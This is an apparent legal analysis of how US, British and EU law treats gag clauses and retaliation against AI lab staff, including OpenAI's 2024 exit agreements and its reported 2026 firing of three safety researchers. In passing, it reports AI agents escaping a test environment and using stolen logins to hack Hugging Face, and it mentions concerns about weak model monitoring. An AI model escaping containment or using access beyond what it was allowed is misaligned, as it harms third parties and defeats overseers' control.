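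The supermarket company Ralphs had a policy that required employees to take legal disputes to arbitration and barred them from disclosing the existence, content or outcome of an arbitration. Terri Brown, a security guard, brought a class action in 2009 over missed meal and rest breaks, according to HR Law Watch's *NLRB Composition Shifts With Macy’s Arrival* (2026). When Ralphs tried to enforce the policy, she challenged it before the labor board.

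All three members agreed that employees must be free to say that an arbitration exists, according to the board's summary (NLRB, 2026). The Federal Arbitration Act did not override employees' right to discuss their terms of employment in this case, because keeping an arbitration's existence secret has nothing to do with the rules for conducting one. Murphy and Mayer still allowed Ralphs to keep the content and outcome secret. David Prouty, the Democratic member, would have let employees discuss the content as well.

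The agreement on existence is encouraging for lab employees because it included both members who doubt *McLaren*. A non-disparagement clause in a lab's hiring contract or equity plan is a term of employment, so *Ralphs* suggests that staff may at least tell one another it exists, even if the document forbids them to mention it. No statute comparable to the Arbitration Act protects the lab's secrecy.

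*Ralphs* is less helpful for an agreement that a lab first offers when someone leaves, because the case involved a policy imposed on current employees. In the *Valley Radiology* brief, the general counsel also defends a clause that keeps "the fact" of a severance agreement secret. The new majority could treat exit terms as a private settlement with one person, though it is hard to see why employees should be free to mention an arbitration but not the exit terms they will all face one day.

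The board members in *Ralphs* also disagreed about a savings clause, a sentence in a contract that preserves certain rights. The policy's clause preserved access to the labor board. Murphy and Mayer thought it removed any ambiguity, but Prouty found it neither prominent nor clear enough. A lab might add a sentence to its exit agreement saying that nothing in the agreement limits rights under the NLRA. That would probably satisfy the current majority, but an engineer who has never heard of those rights might still stay silent.

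### OpenAI's agreement under each rule

Under *McLaren*, the non-disparagement and secrecy terms in OpenAI's 2024 agreement would almost certainly fail. The lifetime ban on criticism was at least as broad as the hospital's ban in that case, and the secrecy requirement went further than the hospital's, which covered only the agreement's terms. The release of claims and a separate nondisclosure agreement protecting real secrets could both stay.

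The board could order OpenAI to withdraw the terms for engineers and researchers who had no authority over colleagues and did not make policy. *McLaren* doesn't apply to agreements with supervisors or managers, as Proskauer's *Drafter Beware* (2023) notes, so the former head of a safety team might remain bound by the same terms the board had struck from her staff's agreements. She could still file a charge about their agreements, because anyone may file one.

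If the board overruled *McLaren* and returned to *Baylor*, OpenAI's staff would still have a good argument. *Baylor* allowed gag terms only if the agreement didn't affect accrued benefits, and OpenAI threatened to cancel equity its employees had already earned. OpenAI could reply that equity conditional on a release had never fully accrued. A lab that paid extra for silence would pass the test, provided the employee was free to refuse and the lab had done nothing else coercive.

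The general counsel's preferred test would protect employees less. A non-disparagement clause that doesn't mention NLRA rights would probably survive, and so would the secrecy requirement, since neither explicitly waives those rights. Only a term that plainly barred employees from going to the board, or from helping colleagues with a case there, would be likely to fail. The threat to vested equity would make no obvious difference.

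A board decision overruling *McLaren* would not settle how a court should rule if a lab sued over one of these clauses. The Sixth Circuit wrote that judges interpret the NLRA for themselves while paying "careful attention" to the board's view. A federal judge applying Section 3 of the 1932 Act would owe the board even less deference, because the board doesn't administer that Act. But the board enforces nearly the same words in the NLRA. If it no longer objected to companies asking for these promises, an engineer relying on Section 3 would have to explain why hers still conflicts with a policy of protecting workers' joint action.

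## When the lab dismisses the employee instead of suing

A lab can fire an engineer for speaking out, and the 1932 Act does not prevent it. Section 3 restricts what federal courts may do with certain promises, but a lab doesn't need a court to dismiss someone. Most American employees have no fixed term of employment, so the lab usually doesn't have to show that she broke a promise either. Even if a judge ruled that her non-disparagement clause couldn't be enforced against her team's open letter, the lab could dismiss her the next day, and the Act would not restore her job or lost pay.

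Congress had reason to stop there, because in 1932 the Supreme Court had not yet overruled *Adair*, which protected an employer's freedom to fire a worker for belonging to a union. Three years later, Congress risked having a law struck down when it passed the NLRA, which lets the labor board order an employer to rehire a worker. In *Jones & Laughlin Steel* (1937), the Court upheld such an order for ten workers at a Pennsylvania steel plant. An engineer fired over a protected complaint therefore has to turn to the NLRA.

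### From a charge to a remedy

She starts by filing a charge with one of the labor board's regional offices. The charge is a short form describing what the lab did. Filing is free and doesn't require a lawyer. She must file the charge and serve a copy on the lab within six months of the day she learns of her dismissal.

The regional office investigates and decides, on the general counsel's behalf, whether to issue a complaint, the formal accusation that starts a case. The NLRA gives the general counsel "final authority" over this decision. If the regional office turns the engineer down, she can appeal to the general counsel's office in Washington, but no court will review that office's refusal.

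The NLRA does not let a dismissed engineer sue over an unfair labor practice herself. The Supreme Court's decision in *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959) also generally keeps state courts from ruling on conduct that the NLRA arguably protects, although many state retaliation claims rest on other grounds and survive. She could therefore lose a good NLRA claim before a judge hears it.

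If the general counsel issues a complaint, an administrative law judge hears the evidence, the board reviews the decision, and either side can then go to a federal appeals court. This can take years. Ronald Vincer, who objected to his plastics company's COVID-19 precautions, lost his job in March 2020, and about five years later the Third Circuit sent his case back to the board. While a case is pending, the board can ask a federal court to reinstate the employee. But in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), a case about fired baristas, the Supreme Court required the board to meet the same demanding test as anyone else seeking a preliminary injunction.

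An engineer who wins can get her job back, with back pay and interest. The board subtracts what she earned elsewhere, and she has to make a reasonable effort to find work. If she made $30,000 a month and found a job at the same pay after two months, her back pay would be about $60,000. She could also claim equity that would have vested in the meantime, though the lab would probably dispute its value. In 2022 the board began ordering employers to cover other foreseeable financial losses, but appeals courts disagree about whether it has the power to do so. The board cannot award punitive damages.

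These remedies suit a factory worker who has been out of work for a year better than a researcher whom a rival lab hires within weeks. For the researcher, the most valuable part may be an official finding that her old lab broke the law and the notice it must post for her former colleagues.

### Proving why the lab fired her

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for a protected complaint. They cite another reason, such as lateness or a broken security rule, and that reason may be partly true.

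The labor board set out its test for these cases in *Wright Line* (1980). The company had fired Bernard Lamoureux, an inspector at a Massachusetts plant and a leading union supporter, saying that his time records did not match his movements. Under the test, the board's general counsel must first show that protected activity was a motivating factor in the dismissal, which usually means proving that the employer knew about the activity and was hostile to it. The employer can still win by proving that it would have fired the employee anyway, which Lamoureux's employer failed to do.

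The Supreme Court approved the test in *Transportation Management* (1983). The company in that case fired Sam Santillo, a bus driver, soon after he began organizing for a union. It said he had left his keys in the bus and taken unauthorized breaks, but other drivers commonly did the same, and the company had skipped its usual warnings.

A lab employee would look for the same kind of evidence. If an engineer signs a letter about her team's workload and the lab then fires her for emailing a work file to her personal account, she needs to know how it treated other people who did the same. The lab will have trouble with the second step if it only reminded them of the rules, but if it fired all of them, she will probably lose, however much her managers disliked the letter.

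The *Wright Line* test doesn't apply to every dismissal. In *Burnup & Sims* (1964), a company fired two employees who were organizing for a union because it honestly but wrongly believed they had threatened to use dynamite. The Supreme Court held that the dismissals were unlawful despite the company's good faith, because the misconduct was supposed to have happened during organizing, which the law protects. Otherwise, an employee could lose her job over someone else's mistake about what she did while organizing.

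### The president's power over the labor board

In June 2026 the Supreme Court made the labor board more dependent on the president. It ruled 6-3 that President Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons the law required, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The decision overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect members of independent agencies from dismissal.

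The ruling affects about two dozen multi-member agencies, including those that handle labor disputes (Schonfeld, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies*, 2026), even though the case was not about the labor board. The NLRA allows the president to remove a board member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, and that limit now looks unenforceable.

In January 2025, before the ruling, Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the labor board. That left the board with too few members to decide cases for most of that year.

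A board member now has to consider that she could be fired for ruling against a company the president favors. That is worrying for AI lab employees, because the government has strong interests in the largest labs and no other body can enforce the NLRA for their employees. The president's new removal power may also make the law less stable. Presidents used to be able to change the board's majority only as members' five-year terms ended. Now they can replace members on their first day in office, so the board could overturn and restore a precedent like *McLaren* more quickly.

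The ruling probably matters less at the start of a case. The general counsel, who decides whether to take up an engineer's charge, already had little independence, because presidents of both parties had fired general counsels at will. The ruling may even help employees in one respect. Companies had asked courts to halt labor board cases by arguing that the members' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional, and that objection has little point once the protection is gone.

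### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dispute over three OpenAI researchers shows how these rules might apply to an AI lab. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

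OpenAI's inquiry into the three reportedly began with a press article about Astra, a new model said to use a design that makes its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. In September its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI found the chats with Greenblatt were set to disappear.

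OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. It says each broke the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not publicly described any specific violation.

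The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and they say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

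### A promise for the 1932 Act to void

The three researchers almost certainly promised to keep OpenAI's information confidential, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he joined. Their contracts are not public, so it is unknown how broad the promises were or whether the contracts included a non-disparagement clause.

For now this makes little difference under the 1932 Act. OpenAI dismissed the researchers for what it says were breaches of its policies. It does not appear to have asked a court for damages or an injunction, so there is no relief for Section 3 to forbid.

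Section 3 could matter if OpenAI later sued one of the researchers. Even then, a promise not to reveal the design of an unreleased model is about the hardest kind of gag term to bring under the catch-all clause. The researchers would have a better argument against a rule that barred them from discussing any company matter with outsiders.

A rule that broad could also help them before the labor board. In *Continental Group* (2011), the board held that an employer may not discipline someone under an unlawfully broad rule for conduct that is protected, or close enough to protected conduct to raise the same concerns. The researchers would therefore want the exact wording of the policies they supposedly broke. They would also have to show that the NLRA protects their conduct or something close to it.

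### Whether the researchers acted together

The three researchers' clearest joint act was a letter they published on October 8. In it, they asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and maintain an open culture. The letter was plainly concerted activity, but OpenAI had already fired them, so it cannot have been the reason for their dismissal.

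Their actions before October are more important but less clear. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, they campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. If they coordinated this campaign, or tried to win over colleagues, it was probably concerted activity. The general counsel would need messages, meeting notes or witnesses to prove it, and would also have to show that the people who decided to dismiss them knew about it.

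Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies used the term in an open letter calling for such a slowdown. If she helped organize the letter, that was concerted activity. But her only connection to it in the available accounts is the term, and OpenAI's stated reason for firing her is unrelated to the letter.

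Korbak's conversations with METR are harder to fit into the legal definition. An employee who answers an evaluator's questions because his employer assigned him to is doing his job, not joining with coworkers to change something. So Korbak's best answer to the misconduct charge, that talking to METR was his job, doesn't help him under the NLRA. He could avoid this problem if he had also used the conversations to pass on complaints his colleagues shared, but that might support OpenAI's claim that he exceeded his role.

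### Whether they acted for mutual aid

This is probably the weakest part of a claim. The researchers' known concerns were about whether humans can monitor advanced models and whether outsiders can check a lab's work. Both are mainly about danger to the public. Under *Orchard Park*, the labor board would probably compare these concerns to the nurses' concern for their residents, which it did not consider mutual aid or protection.

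The researchers' request for an open culture comes closer. Whether employees can disagree with management without losing their jobs is a working condition, and the three argued in the October letter that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. But they would need to show that they had raised the issue before OpenAI fired them. An earlier message objecting to restrictions on what staff could say, or asking for protection from reprisals, might help them more than all their warnings about model monitoring.

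The Hugging Face incident may also have involved a complaint about working conditions. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites *The New York Times*. If the employees also said that their team was too small or too rushed to do the monitoring, their warning could have been protected. Public information doesn't show whether they raised workload or whether either was among the three employees OpenAI fired.

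### Whether they were covered employees

Korbak and Balesni were researchers, most of whom the NLRA covers. OpenAI would have to prove that one of them was excluded, for example by showing that he assigned work to colleagues using independent judgment. ABC News reported that Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He might be excluded as a managerial employee if executives routinely adopted his positions as company policy, but probably not if he drafted proposals for other people to accept or reject.

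Wang's title does not settle whether she was a supervisor under the NLRA, since a program manager may manage schedules and budgets without having authority over anyone. More relevant is her statement on social media, reported by Forlini, that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She would count as a supervisor if she could effectively recommend whom to hire, but not if she only arranged interviews. Public accounts do not describe her role in enough detail to tell which she did. They also do not say where each of the three was based, which would matter if any of them worked outside the United States.

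### Whether confidentiality defeats the claim

The answer depends mainly on what the three told Greenblatt, which perhaps only the people in those chats know. If they gave him details of unreleased model designs without permission, OpenAI would almost certainly win, because leaking a trade secret isn't protected activity and a lab could easily show that it fires people for it.

OpenAI had allowed researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, the safety organization where Greenblatt then worked, to examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident. It is unclear whether Greenblatt was one of them or what he was entitled to see. Sharing information that OpenAI had already cleared for him would be a poor basis for dismissal. Balesni says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, which suggests that he considered what he could share, though his judgment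 may have differed from OpenAI's.

If the researchers shared nothing confidential but OpenAI honestly believed they had, the result could depend on which precedent applies. Under *Wright Line*, an employer can win by showing that it acted on a reasonable belief in misconduct and would have done the same without the employee's protected activity. Under *Burnup & Sims*, that belief is no defense if the supposed leak was part of the protected activity. The researchers would therefore want to argue that the Signal chats were protected, but they would again have difficulty showing that the chats were for mutual aid.

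The three call OpenAI's explanation a pretext, and some of the facts support them. OpenAI apparently put nothing in writing for Korbak. It also dismissed three people who had pressed for the same kind of openness at about the same time, although its reason for firing Wang had no obvious connection to METR or Greenblatt. Many employees probably keep access to systems they no longer need. If OpenAI had not fired anyone else for keeping such access, she would have a good argument under the second step of *Wright Line*, provided she had first proved that protected activity was a motive.

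But a single investigation can uncover different violations by different people, so OpenAI may have given three explanations without changing its story. The company also had an independent reason to investigate, because details of an important model had appeared in the press. The three researchers deny being the source. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak to outside researchers. He disputed the accusation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document. OpenAI could cite his dismissal to show that it treats outside sharing consistently. The three could argue instead that it shows OpenAI often calls ordinary contact with outside researchers a leak.

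The researchers cannot use the disappearing messages to prove that their chats were innocent, and OpenAI may be unable to prove what the messages contained. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so the setting alone is weak evidence of a leak. Still, an employee who expects to dispute a dismissal would be better off with a record.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They requested answers by November 13, but no public reply appears to have settled these questions.

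On the facts known so far, the researchers would probably lose an NLRA case even if OpenAI treated them unfairly. Their case would be much stronger if evidence emerged that they had organized colleagues against limits on what staff could say and that OpenAI's leaders resented the organizing.

### The filing deadline

None of the three appears to have filed a labor board charge or lawsuit that was public by early December 2026, but they still have time to file. News of the dismissals broke on October 1 in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, also from CBS News, quotes OpenAI as writing on October 9 that it had parted ways with them "last week." So the dismissals happened between Monday, September 28 and Thursday, October 1, and Free Press Journal dates them to October 1.

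Six months from those dates is between March 28 and April 1, 2027. March 28 is a Sunday, so it would be safest to file the charge and serve it on OpenAI by Friday, March 26. A separate charge over the demand to see their phones would have an earlier deadline, because those meetings took place in September. A colleague still at OpenAI or an advocacy group could also file for them.

The general counsel, Crystal Carey, would then decide whether to proceed. She has asked the board to reconsider its ruling in Vincer's favor and has made clearing the backlog her priority, so she seems unlikely to use this case to expand what counts as mutual aid. The three may have better prospects under state retaliation law. However, late amendments to California's AI law narrowed which employees it protects, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

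## Laws that void gag terms for safety reports directly

Several laws, like the 1932 ban, make certain private promises unenforceable for a public reason, but they protect reporting instead of organizing. An engineer can rely on one of them when acting alone, even if she wants nothing for herself or her coworkers. But she has to report a problem the law covers to someone the law allows her to tell, and most of these laws do little for someone who goes to a newspaper.

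### California's SB 53

The law that fits AI labs most closely is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

California's SB 53 says a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents certain employees from reporting certain dangers. The developer also may not retaliate against them for reporting. SB 53 goes further than Section 3 of the 1932 Act because it forbids the lab to enter into such a contract and also applies in state court. It doesn't expressly void the forbidden contracts, but California courts generally refuse to enforce unlawful terms. Because the ban covers enforcing a contract as well as entering into one, it should also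 apply to promises employees made before 2026.

The ban voids only the part of a promise that blocks a protected report. A lab could keep a lifetime non-disparagement clause if it added an exception for these reports, and the clause would still stop an engineer from calling the lab reckless on a podcast.

SB 53 protects only "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. It covers an evaluator who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon, even if she is a supervisor whom the NLRA would exclude. It probably doesn't cover a software engineer who comes across the same test results in a shared folder. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees, so a freelance tester or a researcher who has resigned can't count on the law's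 protection.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's own safety rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

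- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. She doesn't have to prove that she is right or wait until someone is hurt. But the definition leaves out serious harms that build up slowly. For example, it doesn't cover a chatbot that contributes to psychotic episodes in two hundred users, one at a time, because no single incident harms more than 50 people.

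According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI says the firing was unrelated to the issues she raised. Either way, child-safety concerns would usually fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

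Reports of violations may be more useful day to day. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. If a large lab promises in its framework to have outsiders test each model before release, and managers skip the testing, the lab has broken the law. A covered employee can report the violation without estimating how many people the model might kill.

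SB 53 protects her reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not clearly protect conversations like those Tomek Korbak had with METR. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face incident did choose recipients the law covers. To be protected, they would also have needed to hold a covered job and reasonably believe there was a catastrophic risk or a violation.

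Large developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the law overall but welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to tell staff about their rights.

If the lab punishes a covered employee for a protected report, she can sue the lab herself, which the NLRA doesn't allow. She has to show that the report was a contributing factor. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report, for legitimate, independent reasons. The *Wright Line* test is easier for employers because they only have to show that they more likely than not would have done the same.

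A judge can grant temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the lab broke the law, and must consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten the employee's colleagues into silence. If the employee wins, the court may order the lab to pay her legal fees. SB 53 doesn't mention back pay or damages, so she would presumably have to seek those under California's general rules. The law's fines of up to $1 million per violation don't apply to retaliation.

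It is too early to say how much employees use the law. The attorney general must publish anonymized information about their reports every year, starting in January 2027.

### California's general rules

Employees not covered by SB 53 can still use Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency, to someone at the company with authority over them, or to someone there with the power to fix the problem. Employers may not adopt or enforce a rule that prevents these reports, or retaliate against employees for making them.

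SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right under Section 1102.5 to report violations of the new law. Section 1102.5 therefore protects the software engineer who found the test results if the results show that the lab broke its own framework, but probably not if they show only that the model is dangerous. Section 1102.5 also has an exception for rules that protect trade secrets, and SB 53 does not repeat that exception for covered employees.

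Section 232.5 of the Labor Code bars employers from requiring employees to keep quiet about their working conditions, making them sign away the right to discuss those conditions, or punishing them for doing so. The section doesn't require concerted activity or limit who may hear the information. An evaluator in California, acting alone, could therefore tell a reporter that her team had worked through several nights before a release.

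The section doesn't allow employees to disclose proprietary information, and a lab might say that its testing schedule is proprietary. The lab could also cite *Garmon* to keep the claim out of state court, though that argument should be weaker against an evaluator who spoke only for herself.

California courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy, which must come from a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), a quality inspector objected that his company was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection, and he later lost his job. The California Supreme Court let his claim proceed because federal aviation safety regulations expressed the policy he relied on. An AI evaluator's job is much like his, and since January 2026 she has been able to cite SB 53. If she won, she could recover damages for emotional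 distress and perhaps punitive damages.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York is an exception, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A bill in Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would close this gap nationally. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

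The bill would protect reports of an "AI violation," which means a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It sets no minimum number of victims. It covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job.

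The bill defines the violation as the company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. An engineer who discovers a dangerous capability in the morning and tells her manager at noon might therefore be unprotected, because the lab has not yet failed to respond. A judge would probably read the bill generously, because a narrow reading would discourage people from raising problems early.

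The permitted recipients include managers, regulators, law enforcement agencies and any member of Congress, but not the press. Bullock and Arnold add that reports of highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify.

A dismissed employee would file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't ruled within 180 days, she could take the case to a jury in federal court. She could win reinstatement, damages and twice her back pay. An engineer who would get $60,000 in back pay under the NLRA would get about $120,000 instead.

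Congress has passed whistleblower laws industry by industry, including for nuclear energy and airlines, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out. The AI bill borrows its complaint procedure from the airline law, which normally gives employees only 90 days to file. Someone who noticed only the bill's much longer time limits for going to court could miss that deadline.

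The rights in the bill "may not be waived or altered by any contract," policy or condition of employment, including an arbitration agreement. That wording should be clear enough to override the Arbitration Act, unlike the NLRA's wording, which the Supreme Court found insufficient in *Epic Systems*.

The bill gives an employee a right not to suffer retaliation and stops her from signing that right away. Unlike Section 3, it doesn't bar courts from enforcing a gag term. It also doesn't forbid a lab to ask for one. Bullock and Arnold think the bill clearly resolves the problem of broad nondisclosure agreements. That seems right if a lab cancels a former employee's equity because she wrote to a senator, since the bill covers discrimination in the terms of "post-employment."

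The bill's protection is less certain if the lab sues the employee for damages. The bill protects only a "lawful act," and the lab would argue that breaking a contract isn't lawful. A judge would have good reason to reject this argument, because accepting it would let a contract defeat the protection, but the bill would be safer if it settled the point explicitly.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page lists it as still in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. It is unclear whether the amendment survived.

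### Federal bills that would override state law

Later federal bills could leave some lab staff with less protection than they have now. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says the June 2026 draft would forbid retaliation against employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law. The summary doesn't mention reports of dangers that don't involve a violation.

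The draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could affect three state laws on frontier developers, presumably including SB 53. A California evaluator could then lose her protection for reporting a catastrophic risk, and the draft would protect her only for reporting violations.

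In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill developed from the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office. The bill has no whistleblower protection, even though Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) identifies Obernolte as the main sponsor of the House version of Grassley's bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before a House committee.

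The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits, or reporting incidents. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't obviously fall under any of these, because they concern what employees report, not what the developer does. The FRONTIER Act also exempts general laws that don't target AI developers, so Sections 1102.5 and 232.5 should remain in force.

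But it could weaken SB 53 indirectly. If California could no longer require a lab to follow a published safety framework, an employee could no longer report the lab for breaking that requirement. The FRONTIER Act has its own framework requirement, and Section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so much of the protection might be restored, though with the exception for trade secrets.

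Other proposals also raise the concern that federal law could override state whistleblower protections. In September, Senate negotiators were debating a bill that would make AI companies show they were taking reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). That draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would override state laws on much the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any of these bills could avoid the problem by expressly preserving state whistleblower protections.

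### Securities, harassment and trade secrets

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement." The SEC can penalize a company for an agreement's wording even if the agreement silenced nobody, and the SEC has applied the rule to privately held companies.

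In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They said the agreements made employees give up their right to the SEC's financial rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty.

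The rule helps only if the concern has some connection to securities law. If a lab tells investors that it tests every model thoroughly and an evaluator knows that it doesn't, she may be able to report the lab for misleading them. A danger that the lab has honestly disclosed wouldn't qualify. The Dodd-Frank Act, the statute behind the rule, protects her against dismissal only if she reports to the SEC itself, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* (2018).

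The SEC also pays for useful information. It had awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward, which could matter to an engineer risking $1.7 million in equity.

Congress came closest to repeating Section 3 in the Speak Out Act of 2022. The Act makes nondisclosure and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in sexual harassment or assault disputes if the parties agreed to them before the dispute arose. It isn't limited to federal courts, and it lets people speak to anyone, including the press. It doesn't cover warnings about dangerous models and provides no remedy for dismissal. Still, Congress was recently willing to make such clauses unenforceable for one subject of public importance.

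Trade-secret claims need separate treatment because they don't depend on a promise. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, nobody is liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity could cover the design of an unreleased model, but it does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract. It also doesn't protect an engineer who reports a danger that no law forbids, because it requires a suspected violation.

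### Britain and the European Union

Staff in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, have stronger legal protection than most of their American colleagues. Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The section applies to exit agreements as well as employment contracts.

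A protected disclosure can be about a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, as long as the worker reasonably believes that disclosing it is in the public interest. The disclosure can be protected even if no one has broken the law, and the law sets no minimum number of victims.

British law also protects some disclosures to the press. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. She must normally have told her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances. If her employer fires her for a protected disclosure, she can claim compensation without the usual cap.

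The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to ensure that no agreement or condition of employment can waive its protections. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. They may go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or if the authorities fail to act in time.

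The directive protects reports of legal breaches, not reports of danger in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger could be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on the directive just because her lab sells its models in Europe.

### The laws compared

| Law | Promise voided | Act protected | Recipients allowed | People covered | Remedy for dismissal |
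|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Contracts and rules that prevent protected reports | Reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people at the lab | Employees responsible for safety risks | Lawsuit, temporary court order, legal fees |
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Rules and policies that prevent protected reports | Reporting a suspected violation of law | Government agencies, certain people at the company | Employees | Lawsuit |
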